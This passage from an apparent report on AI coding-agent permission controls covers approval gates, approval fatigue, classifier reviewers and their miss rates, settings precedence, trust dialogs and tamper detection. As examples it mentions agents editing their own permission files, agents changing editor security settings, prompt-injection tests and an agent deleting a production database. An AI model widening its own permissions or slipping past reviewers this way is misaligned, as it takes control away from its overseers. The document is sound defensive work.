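2. If it has already released that action in the same run, it refuses the repeat.
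3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The framework can still start a parallel branch during a pause, but a gated action on that branch now has to wait for its own decision. Reads and other unprotected work continue. If the wrapper can't reach SoundGate, it doesn't perform the action. A developer can also set a time limit, after which an unanswered request is rejected. SoundGate accepts only decisions with a cryptographic tag, so an agent without the secret key can't approve its own request.

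In another 1,200 runs with the same four models, SoundGate let no action through during the pause. It also prevented the failures that Khan had found in each framework. To check its effect on legitimate work, Khan ran 20 retail tasks from τ-bench and approved every write automatically. All 20 writes went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds, in tasks that typically took more than half a minute. A version that saves its records to disk before replying, so that they survive a crash, took about 7 to 11 milliseconds per action in a separate test. Both delays are much shorter than the time a person needs to read a request.

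SoundGate protects only actions that pass through it. Khan used the operating system to block a tool's other network connections, but the tool could still write to a shared file that another program will read. Khan's guarantee doesn't cover such writes, so whoever deploys the gate has to handle them. In a separate demonstration, Landlock limited a tool to one working folder and blocked its writes elsewhere. Protecting a settings file in the same way would mean blocking the agent's tools from writing to it and having a trusted program make the change after approval.

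*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Khan, who has supplied the code for review. Formal proofs support the logic that decides whether to release an action, but they don't cover the frameworks or show that a developer has wrapped every tool. Most of the tests recorded generic actions in a log, and one sent a real web request. None held an edit to a permission file and then checked what reached the disk.

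## How people and automated reviewers perform at approval requests

An approval gate can hold every action it should and still let a harmful change through, because the person reviewing the request may approve it. Ana, the project owner in the earlier example, might approve forty harmless requests in an afternoon and then approve the forty-first without reading it, though it removes the restriction on `git push`. Researchers call this approval fatigue. She might also read a request carefully but be unable to tell what it will change, as with a build command that runs a hidden script.

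### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that, since most requests are probably harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Differences in attention can't explain the whole gap, because people also reject plans when they want the work done differently.

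Many users reduce how often they are asked for approval. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be watching the work instead of approving each step. That is a reasonable way to supervise ordinary coding, but a change to a permission rule may already be in force by the time they interrupt.

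Wu and colleagues also surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents and 43% among those who did not. This second difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

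Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production configurations without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, settings files are well suited to human approval, because the request can show exactly which lines would change.

These habits are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

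*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews pre-agent studies of browser warnings and security dialogs, which found that repeated exposure can reduce attention, an effect called habituation. Studies of Android permissions found that people paid limited attention to the requests and often didn't understand them. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A harness that offers "don't ask again" to a tired user risks treating fatigue as a preference.

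### Tests with planted requests

Researchers have to plant harmful requests to measure how often people miss them. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a second model as the reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

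The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

The results also call for caution because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic sells the reviewer that performed best in the comparison, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study. That omission matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. But even if people working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss more than half of them.

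People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

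| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model, which referred doubtful actions to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| Rules the person wrote beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved every one that went ahead. In the third group, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

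The requests in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, and each session had at most 18 requests. Both features probably helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Unrequested actions can also be welcome. In the first group, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan worked alone, with no institutional ethics review. Neither experiment was designed to test edits to an agent's permission settings.

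### Would asking less often help?

If too many requests wear reviewers out, a system could ask for approval only when an agent writes to a governance-critical file. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 writes a month, 2,000 of them to governance-critical files, and 1% of the writes in each group are bad. Reviewers would then see the 20 bad writes to governance-critical files but not the 980 bad writes to ordinary files.

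The calculation uses the miss rates from Anthropic's experiment as the chance that a reviewer misses a bad write. These are 95% for a reviewer who has answered 50 prompts and 83% for one early in a session. The last row is for a hypothetical, more careful reviewer who misses 20%.

| Writes that need approval | Chance of missing a bad write | Bad governance-critical writes let through | Bad ordinary writes let through |
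|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 95% | 19 of 20 | 931 of 980 |
| Only the 2,000, no gain in attention | 95% | 19 of 20 | 980 of 980 |
| Only the 2,000, early-session attention | 83% | 16.6 of 20 | 980 of 980 |
| Only the 2,000, careful review | 20% | 4 of 20 | 980 of 980 |

With early-session attention, selective gating stops 2.4 more bad governance-critical writes than gating everything, but it lets through 49 more bad ordinary writes. It therefore reduces total harm only if a bad governance-critical write does more than about 20 times as much damage as a bad ordinary one (49 ÷ 2.4). With the careful reviewer, it stops 15 more bad governance-critical writes, and the threshold falls to about three times. If people pay no more attention when asked less often, selective gating stops no more bad governance-critical writes than gating everything, and its only benefit is less review work.

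The result therefore depends on how much more carefully people review when they get fewer requests. The 1% rate of bad writes doesn't affect the threshold, because doubling it would double both the gain and the loss. But if the share of governance-critical writes were 1% instead of 2%, the threshold would roughly double.

The table leaves out two points in favour of selective gating. In Yan's study, participants who had to allow or refuse every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each. At that pace, reviewing 100,000 writes a month would take around 220 hours, while reviewing 2,000 would take under four and a half. A team with the larger workload would probably switch the prompts off. Bad ordinary writes are also easier to catch later, when someone reviews the finished work.

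There is little evidence for the key assumption that people review requests better when they get fewer of them. In Yan's study, cutting the requests from 18 to 10 brought no improvement, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone. The survey result on diffs suggests that the content of a request matters too. A gate that sends few requests is more likely to work if each one shows the changed lines.

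### The argument for human decisions

Wang, Li and Tian, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, argue that engineers can't remove people from these decisions, because the question is always whether an action matches what the user wants. They give five reasons:

1. A model that checks an action against the user's request depends on an imprecise standard. "Fix this bug" doesn't settle which files the agent may change, and "read the file and follow its instructions" can authorise an attacker's text.
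2. Some of the necessary information isn't in the request at all, such as a limit the user never thought to mention. Even a perfect model couldn't supply it.
3. An attacker who can manipulate the agent with planted text may be able to manipulate the reviewing model in the same way.
4. A rule written by the user, such as one that allows reading in a single folder, states the user's intent directly, and software can check it exactly.
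5. None of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model alone to infer what the user intended.

The second reason applies especially to governance-critical files. Whether a colleague should be able to message the agent depends on facts that may be known only to the owner and that appear in neither the file nor the request. The fourth reason supports rules set in advance more than it supports approval prompts, and Yan's participants mostly declined to decide things in advance when they could. The fifth reason has dated quickly, because the survey describes products as of April 2026 and in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users.

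Wang, Li and Tian accept that current human review is "broken". A single task can produce dozens of prompts, and each "always allow" widens the agent's permissions, which nothing later narrows. They propose filtering the clear cases automatically and having people judge the rest. But the owner's knowledge helps only if the owner stops to use it, and in Anthropic's experiment most testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

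### The case for automated reviewers

A model can review the fiftieth command as thoroughly as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. Automated review also reduces pauses. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

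Anthropic compares auto mode with typical users throughout, and concedes that the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to a reviewing model called the classifier, as do writes to protected paths. An explicit ask rule still brings the request to the user, so an owner who wants to decide personally about edits to `.claude` can add one.

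When Claude Code enters auto mode, it also suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise the most powerful commands would run without the classifier checking them.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, a second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and can overturn the block.

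Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups) and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also leaves out web pages and file contents that the agent has read, because they may contain planted instructions. This partly answers Wang, Li and Tian's third reason, but `CLAUDE.md` is a weak point because the agent can edit the unprotected copy in a project's main folder, and the classifier may later read the edited copy.

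Anthropic's default rules for the classifier block actions such as downloading and running code, deploying to production and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. They also block changes to the agent's own permission configuration. A clear request from the user can lift many of these blocks. Sending secrets or private code to an outside destination is in a stricter category, which Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve.

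Users can add limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it may lose the limit when the harness condenses a long session, but a deny rule isn't lost this way.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended session, the action doesn't run and the agent continues with its other work. Claude Code also denies the action if the classifier's reply is unreadable or if another safety check refuses the classifier's request.

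### How Codex's auto-review works

Codex sends approval requests to the user unless someone turns on auto-review, which sends eligible requests to a reviewer agent instead. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without any extra check. The reviewer handles requests such as those to leave the sandbox, reach a blocked network address or use a connected app in a way that has side effects. The default sandbox keeps an existing `.codex` folder read-only, so changing Codex's project settings from a command requires a request to leave the sandbox, which goes to the reviewer.

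The reviewer looks for leaks of data, searches for credentials, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. According to OpenAI, its answer depends on the level of risk:

| Risk | Decision |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Can go ahead if the policy allows it |
| High | Needs sufficient authorisation from the user and no matching deny rule |
| Critical | Refused |

Codex refuses the action if it can't prepare the request for the reviewer, if the review fails or if it can't interpret the reply. It also doesn't run the action after a timeout, which it reports separately. Both products therefore fail closed on the errors their documentation describes.

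The designs differ most on shell commands inside the project. Claude Code's classifier reviews many of them, while Codex relies on the sandbox to contain them. An organisation can replace part of Codex's review policy with its own text, so how strict the reviewer is depends on what the organisation writes.

### Published error rates

Most of the figures for auto mode come from Anthropic or companies it hired. One exception is *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study that tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the authorised scope or the risk was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the study's main result, a miss rate of 81% over 128 scenarios.

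| Test of auto mode | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Anthropic | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Anthropic | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | 12% missed, then 7% after improvements |
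| 128 ambiguous scenarios | *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 81% missed |

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced interruptions by cutting wrongful blocks to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate to 17%.

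In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. This is the imprecise standard that Wang, Li and Tian describe in their first reason. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

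The independent study's 81% is so much higher partly because it counted risky changes made through ordinary file edits, which never reach the classifier. The study also used only hard cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in everyday work. But an edit to an unprotected file that widens an agent's permissions would also bypass the classifier, and Anthropic's rates for the classifier wouldn't include it.

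OpenAI's guide to auto-review gives no error rates. The only measurement here comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review, and in 19.03% when Codex ran with full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate was only 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and auto mode's classifier had few left to block. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review after the test, which Anthropic says could change the result.

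## Who may change the rules, and where the rules are kept

A human or automated reviewer sees a request only if the harness's settings send it to them. If someone deletes the ask rule for `git push`, Ana never gets the prompt. A filter or gate is only as strong as the protection on the file that configures it, which is why Jing's separation-of-duties design kept the gate's policy out of the agent's reach.

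Claude Code and Codex both read settings from several places, and different people control those places. An organisation that locks its own settings file still needs to know what happens when another file conflicts with it.

### Which source wins

Anthropic gives this order for Claude Code's settings, from highest priority to lowest:

| Source | Location | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
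| Managed | Deployed by the organisation | Administrators |
| Command line | Options given at start-up | Whoever starts the session |
| Local | `.claude/settings.local.json` | The user, for one project |
| Project | `.claude/settings.json` | Anyone who can change the repository |
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` | The user, for all projects |

For an ordinary setting, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-priority source that sets it. Project settings outrank user settings, which lets a team share one setup but also lets a repository override a user's personal choice. For example, Anthropic warns that a project's settings file can re-enable hooks after a user has turned them all off in their personal settings. Turning them off on the command line works because command-line settings outrank project settings.

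Codex has a similar order. OpenAI's *Config basics* lists command-line options first, then project files, the user's own files and a system-wide file.

Claude Code instead merges permission rules from every source, and a deny rule in any source overrides an allow rule in any other. A project's allow rule therefore cannot override a user's deny rule, and no command-line option can lift a managed deny rule. A few other settings also resolve conflicts in favour of the stricter value. One example in Anthropic's *settings reference* is the cap on the model's reasoning effort, where the lowest cap in any file applies.

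This stops one file from lifting another's prohibition, but it doesn't stop a file from permitting something nobody thought to prohibit.

### How a project file could grant rights

Suppose Ana downloads an unfamiliar repository with these lines in its `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)"],
    "additionalDirectories": ["../notes"]
  }
}
```

The first rule lets the agent run any of the project's npm scripts without asking. The repository defines those scripts, so its author would choose which commands run on Ana's machine without her approval. The second entry gives the agent access to a folder beside the project. If the harness merged every source as soon as Ana opened the folder, a stranger would have set her permissions before she typed anything.

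The agent might also write such a file itself, much as agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports changed an editor's security settings.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* sets out three policies a harness could follow. The harness could accept rules from every source, which is simple but lets a repository grant itself rights. It could accept looser rules only from the person's own files, which is safer, but then everyone on a team has to write their own allow rules or answer a prompt for each command. Or it could accept a project's looser rules once the person has said they trust the folder.

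Claude Code mostly follows the third policy. It ignores the project's allow rules and additional folders until Ana accepts a trust dialog that lists them for review. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

For the most permissive settings, Claude Code follows the second policy. It ignores the `auto` and `bypassPermissions` modes when a project file or the local file selects them. But Anthropic says the other modes take effect from any settings file. A project file can therefore start Ana's terminal session in `acceptEdits`, where most file edits need no approval, even if her personal settings choose Manual mode. A harness that guards only its allow rules can miss such settings. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes testing for these gaps by putting a looser value in every setting a project file can contain and checking that nothing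 changes before the user trusts the folder.

Approvals saved in the local settings file normally skip the trust step, so a repository's author could try to exploit this by including a ready-made local file. Claude Code therefore checks whether Git tracks the file. If so, it treats the file's rules as the repository's and waits for trust. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* goes further and requires a harness to store saved approvals only where the model can't write in any mode. A file inside the project meets that requirement only while protected paths or a sandbox cover it.

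### What the trust decision covers

Claude Code records Ana's trust for the root of the Git repository, not for the contents of its settings file. The trust covers the whole repository except any repositories nested inside it. If a colleague adds an allow rule next month, Ana's existing trust would appear to cover it, although the rule wasn't on the list she saw.

One remedy is to tie the approval to a hash of what the person approved. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests this for hooks and tool servers, so that a changed hook needs new approval. In the paper's own harness, however, the hash covers the hook's configuration but not the script it names, so someone could change the script without needing new approval.

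The dialog also needs someone to answer it, so Claude Code never shows it in non-interactive runs, such as those a script starts. It skips an untrusted project's allow rules in these runs, but Anthropic tells users to decide beforehand what else the repository may run. Users can tell Claude Code to ignore project settings or turn off hooks for that run.

Codex applies trust to a project's configuration as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores an untrusted project's settings, hooks and command rules. This is easier to understand than Claude Code's split between rules that loosen restrictions and rules that add them, but it discards any restrictions the project's maintainers placed on the agent.

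A trust dialog works only if people know what they are agreeing to. *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files* criticised the Codex dialog because it warned about prompt injection, but accepting it also loaded the project's configuration, which could run code immediately. PromptArmor, the security company that published the paper, reported this and was told that users were already accepting the risk. In 2026, OpenAI's developers reworded the dialog to make the trust decision explicit. The same update stopped Codex from loading hooks and command rules from untrusted projects, as it had sometimes done before.

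### Rules that only the organisation can change

An administrator can use Claude Code's managed settings to set permission rules that projects and users cannot override. If the administrator denies edits to a folder there, no other settings file can allow them, and by default no mod can either. The administrator can also make the managed file the only settings file whose permission rules apply, so that Claude Code ignores the allow rules in user and project files.

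This guarantee doesn't cover every control. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code merges the sandbox's file rules from all sources, and that a rule allowing a read overrides one denying it. A user can therefore let shell commands read a folder that an administrator has blocked in the sandbox settings. A managed `Read` deny rule still applies to the built-in file tools. An administrator who relies on "deny always wins" has to check that it holds for the layer they are configuring.

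Codex separates an organisation's preferences from its limits. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* calls the preferences "managed defaults" and the limits "requirements". Codex applies the defaults at start-up. Users can change the defaults during a session but can't override the requirements. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* makes the same distinction for the company's command-line tool.

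A requirement for Codex's sandbox might look like this:

```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

If a user's settings then specify full access, which would remove the sandbox, Codex falls back to a permitted mode and notifies the user. This happens whether the user, a script or the agent wrote the disallowed value. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the same requirement among those OpenAI uses for its own staff.

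Administrators can also add command rules to the requirements, but only rules that prompt or forbid; Codex rejects "allow" as a value there. When these rules conflict with a user's, Codex applies the most restrictive one, so the organisation's list can only tighten a user's rules.

If an administrator's requirements for Codex don't mention a setting, users can choose any value for it. But once the administrator lists the permitted permission profiles, OpenAI says that Codex denies every profile not on the list, including any that later versions add. Denying whatever isn't listed is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Leaving unmentioned settings open can surprise an administrator who writes separate requirements for different groups. If Ana belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching set and doesn't fill its gaps from the second, so a limit on approval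 settings in the second set would have no effect on her.

Where the requirements are stored affects who can change them. Codex can read them from OpenAI's servers, from a Mac's device-management profile or from a system file such as `/etc/codex/requirements.toml`. On Linux and macOS, only an administrator can normally write to `/etc`, so that file has the read-only ownership described earlier. The managed defaults are less protected on Windows, where Codex reads them from a folder in the user's home directory. Anything running under the user's account can usually write there, and Codex skips the managed defaults if the file is missing.

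Codex keeps a signed copy of the server's requirements on the machine and uses the signature to detect corruption or alteration. If there is no valid copy and Codex can't reach the server, it continues without those requirements. A limit that must hold during a network failure should therefore also be in the system file or the device-management profile.

Administrators also have to protect files outside the configuration. Codex can require a managed hook to run before every shell command, but it doesn't deliver the script that the hook runs. The organisation installs the script separately, and anyone who can edit it can change what the hook checks.

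### Detecting and reversing a change

Someone with the right permissions can still edit a file by mistake, however the rule sources are arranged, so organisations also look for unwanted changes after files are written.

Version control is the simplest method. If a team keeps `.claude/settings.json` in Git, Git records the author and date of each committed change, and a reviewer can see the changed lines before accepting them into the shared copy. But the harness reads the file from disk, so a change can take effect on the machine where it was made before it is committed. Git also doesn't record changes to personal settings outside the repository.

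A hashed baseline can cover any file. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* describes the method for a whole agent, including its model, system prompt, tool descriptions and software dependencies. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) records a hash of each component in a list called a manifest, then compares it with a second manifest taken from the running system. The check passes only if

*h*(expected[*c*]) = *h*(observed[*c*]) for every component *c*,

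where *h* is the hash function. This can reveal a change that tests of the agent's answers would miss, such as a widened limit in Dispach that has yet to take effect. The comparison shows which component changed, but not who changed it or whether the change was harmful.

The baseline itself needs protection, since an attacker who can rewrite both the settings and the recorded hash can make them match. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes an installer that recomputes the hash of each agent definition it downloads and stops if it doesn't match the recorded hash. The installer also stamps its list of installed definitions with a code computed from the contents and a secret key. By default, the key is on the same machine, where any program running as the same user can read it and forge the stamp. The stamp will therefore reveal a botched merge or an accidental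 edit, but not tampering by a determined attacker or an agent with a shell. A signing key held by the organisation would be stronger, but the software doesn't yet support one.

Alerts help people notice changes sooner. OpenAI's security team receives an alert when its monitoring software detects unusual activity by Codex, such as an unexpected file change. The alert shows what happened but not why, so an automated assistant searches Codex's logs for the user's request, the tool calls and the approval decisions, then sends its analysis to the team. This helps them tell a harmful change from one the user asked for. The settings for sending these logs to the monitoring system are in Codex's own configuration, so OpenAI advises administrators to enforce them centrally. Otherwise, whoever changes the permission rules could also turn off the reporting.

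All these methods are slower than prevention because they compare the file with an earlier version, which they can do only after the file has changed. Suppose an agent widens its permissions at 10:00, Ana starts a new session at 10:05, and a monitoring program runs its hourly hash check at 11:00. By then, the agent may have worked under the wider rules for 55 minutes.

Checking the hash when the harness loads the file would close most of that gap. The bad write would still be on disk, but it would never take effect. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) similarly proposes that once an agent has loaded a skill, nothing may change it for the rest of the session. If the agent tries to change it, a person has to decide whether to approve the change, and the log records the decision with the hashes from before and after. An approved change creates a new version, which needs verification before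 the next session can use it.

Codex restores the old rules in a limited way by reapplying its managed defaults at every start, so a user's changes last only one session. OpenAI still advises administrators to compare local settings with the managed policy periodically. For other files, someone has to restore a backup, which should belong to a separate account for the reasons Chen and colleagues' tests showed. Restoring the file doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. If the wider rules let it publish code or send out a password, Ana also has to withdraw the release or change the password.

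### Credentials tied to a configuration

Another approach lets the agent change its configuration but blocks some of its actions until a person authorises the new version. To push code or send email, an agent needs a credential, such as a token that the remote service accepts. If the credential is valid only for one exact configuration, it stops working after any change.

Several published designs contain parts of this scheme. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a user-signed token containing hashes of the user's and the agent's identity records, so that a service can check which agent is acting and for whom. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes another proposal that cryptographically ties an agent's capabilities to the context in which they were granted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani,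 Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists a changed prompt or model among the reasons to revoke an agent's credentials. It also recommends a new approval when an agent gains a tool, because an agent approved to read a calendar can do much more once it can send email.

Put together, the scheme would work like this:

1. Ana approves a configuration, and a trusted program computes a hash of the permission rules, instruction files, tool list and model version.
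2. An issuing service puts the hash in a signed, short-lived token that lets the agent push to one repository.
3. When the agent tries to push, the trusted program computes the hash again from the configuration now in use.
4. If the hashes match, the push goes ahead. If they differ, the service refuses it and Ana has to authorise the new configuration.

An agent that deleted an entry from its deny list would lose its access to the repository. But the scheme wouldn't stop the agent from taking the previously denied actions on local files, because accessing them requires no token.

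The agent must not control the program that computes the hash, or it could keep reporting the old value. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's keys in hardware and adding attestation, which is signed evidence of the environment the agent is running in. Tools need a similar check, because a provider can change what its tool does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition. Surapani and colleagues consider attestation an open problem for agents that run outside infrastructure their operator controls, which would include most personal laptops. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* summarises a formal result that when agents pass work to each other, one that can't be verified undermines the verification of every agent after it.

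Natural-language instructions are harder to handle because a hash treats every change alike. Correcting a comma in `CLAUDE.md` would cancel the credential, as would removing a safety rule. If the instructions change often, Ana will get many requests to reauthorise harmless edits, which leads to approval fatigue. Leaving the instruction files out of the hash would avoid this, but then someone could rewrite the agent's instructions without affecting its credential. The choice is even harder for memory files, because an agent like OpenClaw updates them as part of its normal work.

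An agent's behaviour can change even when its configuration doesn't. Much of its direction comes during the session, from the user's messages and the files and web pages it reads, and a hash of the configuration doesn't cover any of these. The model processes them all as text, along with its tool definitions, and can't reliably tell authorised instructions from the rest.

The permission may also be vague. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "triage these tickets". An ordinary credential might allow the agent to read files, but it wouldn't specify which tickets, who may see the results or when the task ends. They call for an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the permitted actions, objects and recipients, and the time limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* also proposes translating a user's request into access rules that people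 can inspect. Software could hash and enforce those rules exactly, but if a model translates the request, Ana still has to check that the rules match what she meant.

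## What agent products and frameworks enforce by default

An agent product may include a control that is off by default, or one that is on but doesn't cover the files that hold the agent's own rules. Claude Code's sandbox can stop a Python script from changing the `.claude` folder, but only after someone turns it on. Zed's sandbox keeps Git's files read-only but doesn't cover the built-in editing tool. The number of products with sandboxes or approval prompts is therefore a poor guide to how many protect a settings file by default.

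### How common the controls are

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counted the controls in 21 widely used agent products and frameworks as of April 2026. Sixteen let people limit which files, tools or networks an agent can reach. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 support written policy rules.

The survey's table of policy rules has 14 entries but covers only 11 different systems, because it lists Claude Code three times and Cursor twice, once for each kind of rule. Its table of approval mechanisms names 13 systems, not 15. The survey also counts files such as `CLAUDE.md` as policy, although they work only if the model complies. It codes five of the 14 kinds of policy as relying on that compliance, which makes them prompt prohibitions.

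The survey also sorts products by what they permit before anyone configures them:

| Class of default | Meaning | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything runs until the user restricts it | Aider, Cursor's Auto-Run mode |
| Partial | Common actions run and riskier ones wait | Claude Code, Cursor's ordinary mode |
| Closed | Actions are off until the user permits them | Codex, Gemini CLI |
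| Tiered | Different layers have different defaults | OpenClaw, Amazon Bedrock |

These classes are rough. Auto-Run is a mode that Cursor users choose, so it isn't a default in the ordinary sense. Codex is classed as closed, but it edits files in the project without asking, so the label would mislead someone worried about a settings file there.

The survey also traces every public incident it collected to an open default, including the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025. But more than half of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied concern Claude Code or Codex, neither of which the survey classes as open. Stricter defaults clearly don't prevent harm, though open ones may well be riskier.

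Defaults also set only the initial limits, which saved approvals widen over time. The survey found no product that shows users how far their approvals have widened those limits during a session.

### Six coding harnesses compared

Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six coding harnesses in their paper for the September 2026 SOSP conference on operating systems. The columns for writes describe the built-in file tools, and the last two describe shell commands.

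| Harness | Write inside the project | Write outside it | Default command rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | About 150 | Opt-in |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Deny | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Deny | 75 | Opt-in |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Deny | 122 | Opt-in |

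"With fallback" means that the harness offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Five of the six harnesses had a sandbox, but only Codex and Cursor had it on by default.

Products often combined a strict file tool with an unrestricted shell. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project, but its sandbox for shell commands was optional. Cursor had the opposite arrangement, with file tools that could write anywhere and a shell that started in a sandbox. The number of command rules does not show how strict a product is, because some rules exist to let harmless commands run without a prompt.

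For governance-critical files, it also matters whether users can add a rule for a specific path. In this comparison, only Claude Code and OpenCode supported such rules for their built-in tools. Gemini CLI's rules applied to whole tools, Cursor had a best-effort blocklist, and Codex and VS Code Copilot had no custom rules for these tools. Users of those four harnesses would have needed another kind of control to firmly block edits to a single settings file.

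### Where a new session starts

As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two starting configurations for Codex on a user's own machine. In a folder under version control, Codex recommends a sandbox that allows writes to the project, and it asks the user before doing anything the sandbox doesn't allow. In any other folder, it recommends read-only access. Codex may also start read-only until the user says they trust the folder. Network access is off in each case.

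Version control lets the user undo a bad edit, but the changed rule may take effect before they do. Monitoring doesn't cover that period by default. Codex, for example, exports a log of its tool calls and approval decisions only if someone configures it to.

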